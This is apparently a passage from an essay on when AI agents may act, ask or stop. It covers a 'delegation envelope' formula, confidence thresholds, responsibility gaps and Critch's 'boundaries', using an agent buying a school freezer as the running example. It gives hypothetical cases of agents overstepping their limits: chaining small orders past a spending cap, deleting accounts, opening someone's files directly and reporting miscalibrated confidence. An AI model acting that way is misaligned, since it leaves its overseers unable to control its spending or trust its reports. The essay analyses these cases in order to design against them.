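Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, try to define when an agent should act, ask or stop. They describe a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that the people in charge have approved in advance. The agent acts by itself inside the envelope, asks at the edge, and outside it either passes the matter to someone with more authority or does nothing.

An action *a* has to pass four tests to be inside the envelope *D*:

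*D* = { *a* in *A* : σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*) }

Here *A* is everything the agent could do. Armesto and Kolb's example is rebooking a business trip, but the formula works equally well for a purchase. Suppose the kitchen's freezer has broken and Farah asks the agent to replace it.

| Test | Question | Requirement for the freezer |
|---|---|---|
| σ (semantic) | Is this the right task? | Holds at least 300 litres and fits a 70 cm gap |
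| ε (evidentiary) | Are the grounds good enough? | Price and stock checked within the past hour |
| π (procedural) | Is this the right method? | Agent has compared three quotes and kept a record |
| ι (institutional) | Is the agent allowed to do it? | Approved supplier, total of at most 900 |

If a suitable freezer costs 850 from an approved supplier and the agent has followed the procedure, the agent may order it. If one costs 890 but the delivery charge is unclear, the agent should ask Farah. If the only suitable one costs 1,400 and Farah may spend no more than 1,000, the agent should refer the purchase to whoever can approve it. More thinking won't help in that case, because the agent has already found the right freezer but lacks permission to buy it.

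As written, the formula has no edge, since every action either passes all four tests or doesn't. Armesto and Kolb have a second version for cases where the agent is unsure:

Pr[ σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*) ] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

*R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is, and α is the confidence required to take it. α never falls as seriousness rises. Suppose the school requires 80 per cent confidence for a free reservation and 95 per cent for a non-refundable payment. The agent is 99 per cent sure of three of the tests but only 90 per cent sure of the price, because the web page is several hours old. If these doubts are independent, its overall confidence is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 87 per cent, so it may reserve the freezer but not pay for it. If it checks the price again and becomes 99 per cent sure of it, its overall confidence rises to about 96 per cent and it may pay.

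Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes much the same principle for computer security, that delegated authority should narrow as the evidence becomes thinner or the assumptions less certain. Accountable people must set the limits in advance, and the agent may not set its own. But evidence is often thinnest in an emergency, when a quick response matters most. Dykstra's answer resembles the law's treatment of Tomas. An agent defending a network may act quickly to contain a suspected attack temporarily, but an operator must confirm any lasting change.

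The calculation is reliable only if the agent's confidence is accurate, and Dykstra warns that current AI systems express almost the same confidence whether or not they have good grounds for it. If Farah's agent reports 99 per cent confidence on each test but is right only 90 per cent of the time, its real chance of passing all four is about 66 per cent, and it will still pay for the freezer. Dykstra therefore wants something other than the agent to check the evidence. For a freezer, a simple program that reads the current price from the supplier would be enough. Checking independently whether the agent has understood what Farah wants is much harder.

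A series of permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. If the limit of 900 applies to each order, the agent could buy a freezer for 880 and then a service contract for 400. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a rule for whole sequences, which can cap the total or stop an agent from both preparing and approving a payment.

Nobody has yet shown that envelopes work better than the alternatives. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company, present a framework and a plan for testing it, but no experimental results. They propose counting both an agent's unauthorised actions and the times it asks unnecessarily. This is sensible, because an agent that asks about everything never exceeds its authority but saves Farah no work. They concede that an authorised action can still be wrong, since the school's own rules may be bad.

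### Can an AI agent be responsible?

The agent has tasks and limits, but it isn't clear that it can also have responsibilities. It can clearly be responsible in Hart's causal sense, because an agent that deletes the accounts has caused the loss. It is less clear whether it can be responsible in his role sense. The school can assign the freezer to the agent, and the agent can do what a responsible buyer would do, but whether it then has a duty depends on disputed questions about what kind of thing it is.

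Accountability and liability are harder still. The agent can explain what it did, but the explanation may not match what led to the action. The agent also has no money to pay for the freezer. Dykstra notes that people can question or penalise a human colleague who signs off on a change, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias started the debate about responsibility for learning machines with "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. The maker of an ordinary lift can predict how it will behave. But if the lift's controller goes on learning from the passengers, it may behave in ways that neither the maker nor the owner could have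 foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame them, and there would be no point in blaming the lift. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

Daniel Tigard replied in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising and imposing penalties, and that these are flexible enough to deal with new technology. When one of them doesn't apply, others may. A more ordinary reply to Matthias is that a dog's owner can't predict everything the dog will do, but people reasonably hold her to account for choosing to let it off the lead. The school likewise chose to give an unpredictable agent access to its accounts.

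The reply works best when the risk was known and somebody clearly made the choice. It works less well when a developer, a software supplier, a school and a cook each made a small part of the choice, which is again the problem of many hands.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in "Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare" (2015) that a person of sufficiently high rank could fill the gap by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as one of the burdens of a prestigious post. Maximilian Kiener argued in "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022) that people can voluntarily take responsibility for harms an AI system causes, even when they were not at fault.

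This lets injured people know whom to ask, but it could also become a way of hiring scapegoats. Under Fayol's parity rule, a person who answers for an agent needs authority over it, so the volunteer should at least be able to restrict the agent and switch it off. Dykstra similarly argues that human supervisors can't supply accountability just by being present. They need evidence, time and the power to intervene. If Farah gets two hundred requests for approval a day, her approvals provide very little accountability because she has too little time to review each request.

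The gap that worries Matthias mainly concerns who is accountable and liable after something has gone wrong. The school can still decide beforehand who will look after the agent. If only people can be fully responsible, the agent may act only within the authority that people delegate to it. Farah can delegate her authority to spend 900 on a freezer, but not the accounts office's authority over its files, which she doesn't have. The agent's knowledge doesn't extend the authority she gave it, and that authority should end when she leaves the job.

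Emergencies are difficult for an agent with a borrowed domain. Tomas gained a temporary domain when Ines couldn't be reached. Suppose the agent monitors the kitchen's sensors at night and detects gas in the building next door, while Farah is asleep with her phone off. A human caretaker would call the emergency services, and in Germany could be prosecuted for doing nothing. Under the OpenAI rule of 2025, the agent should warn Farah but take no action of its own outside the conversation. That is too strict if the agent can make a phone call and someone may die. The school can solve the problem if it thinks to authorise such calls in advance. This would do little harm, because a mistaken call can be put right.

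### Protecting other people's boundaries

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch began a series of essays called "Boundaries". The essays describe what an agent must leave alone, whereas an envelope lists what it may do. A cell's membrane, a person's skin and a country's border are all boundaries that control what passes between the inside and the outside.

Critch divides the world into four parts. *V* is the inside of the protected system and *E* is its environment. The boundary has a passive part, *P*, through which the environment affects the system, and an active part, *A*, through which the system affects the environment. He measures how far the environment gets in by other routes:

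I( *V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P* )

The primes on *V*′ and *A*′ denote the next moment. The expression measures the extra information that the environment gives about the system's next state once we know the current state of the system and its boundary. If all outside influence comes through *P*, this extra information is zero. A similar expression measures what leaks out other than through *A*.

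A person who writes to Medicare to ask for a file uses the passive boundary, since an official reads the letter and decides what to send. An agent that opens the file directly gets the information without an official deciding to release it. The agent has crossed a boundary even if its instructions never mentioned Medicare.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, hopes to use boundaries in mathematical specifications for very capable AI systems. His hypothesis, still unproven, is that a fairly small set of prohibitions, mostly against violating people's boundaries, might be enough to rule out catastrophes. If so, nobody would need to write down everything humans value. That would be a great advantage, because people agree much more about prohibitions, such as not breaking into each other's houses, than about how to live.

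Boundaries cover cases that a mandate omits. Farah will never list every file her agent should not open, and with boundaries she doesn't need to. Boundaries also apply to an agent with no identifiable principal, whereas an envelope does not. But they do little to limit what the agent may do with the things Farah has given it. If it spends 1,400 of the school's money on a freezer, the supplier has agreed to the sale and the agent has used access that the school gave it, so it has broken a limit on its authority rather than a boundary.

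The mathematical version also misses some wrongs and forbids some innocent acts. A lie enters through the victim's ears, which are part of the passive boundary, so the measure doesn't count it as an intrusion. The control reading does, because the liar is trying to settle a decision that belongs to somebody else. Exhaust fumes enter people's lungs without their consent, so a strict ban on crossing boundaries would stop the van that delivers the freezer. Someone still has to decide which crossings matter, and people disagreed about that long before there were AI agents, as in the case of the growers along the Rhine.
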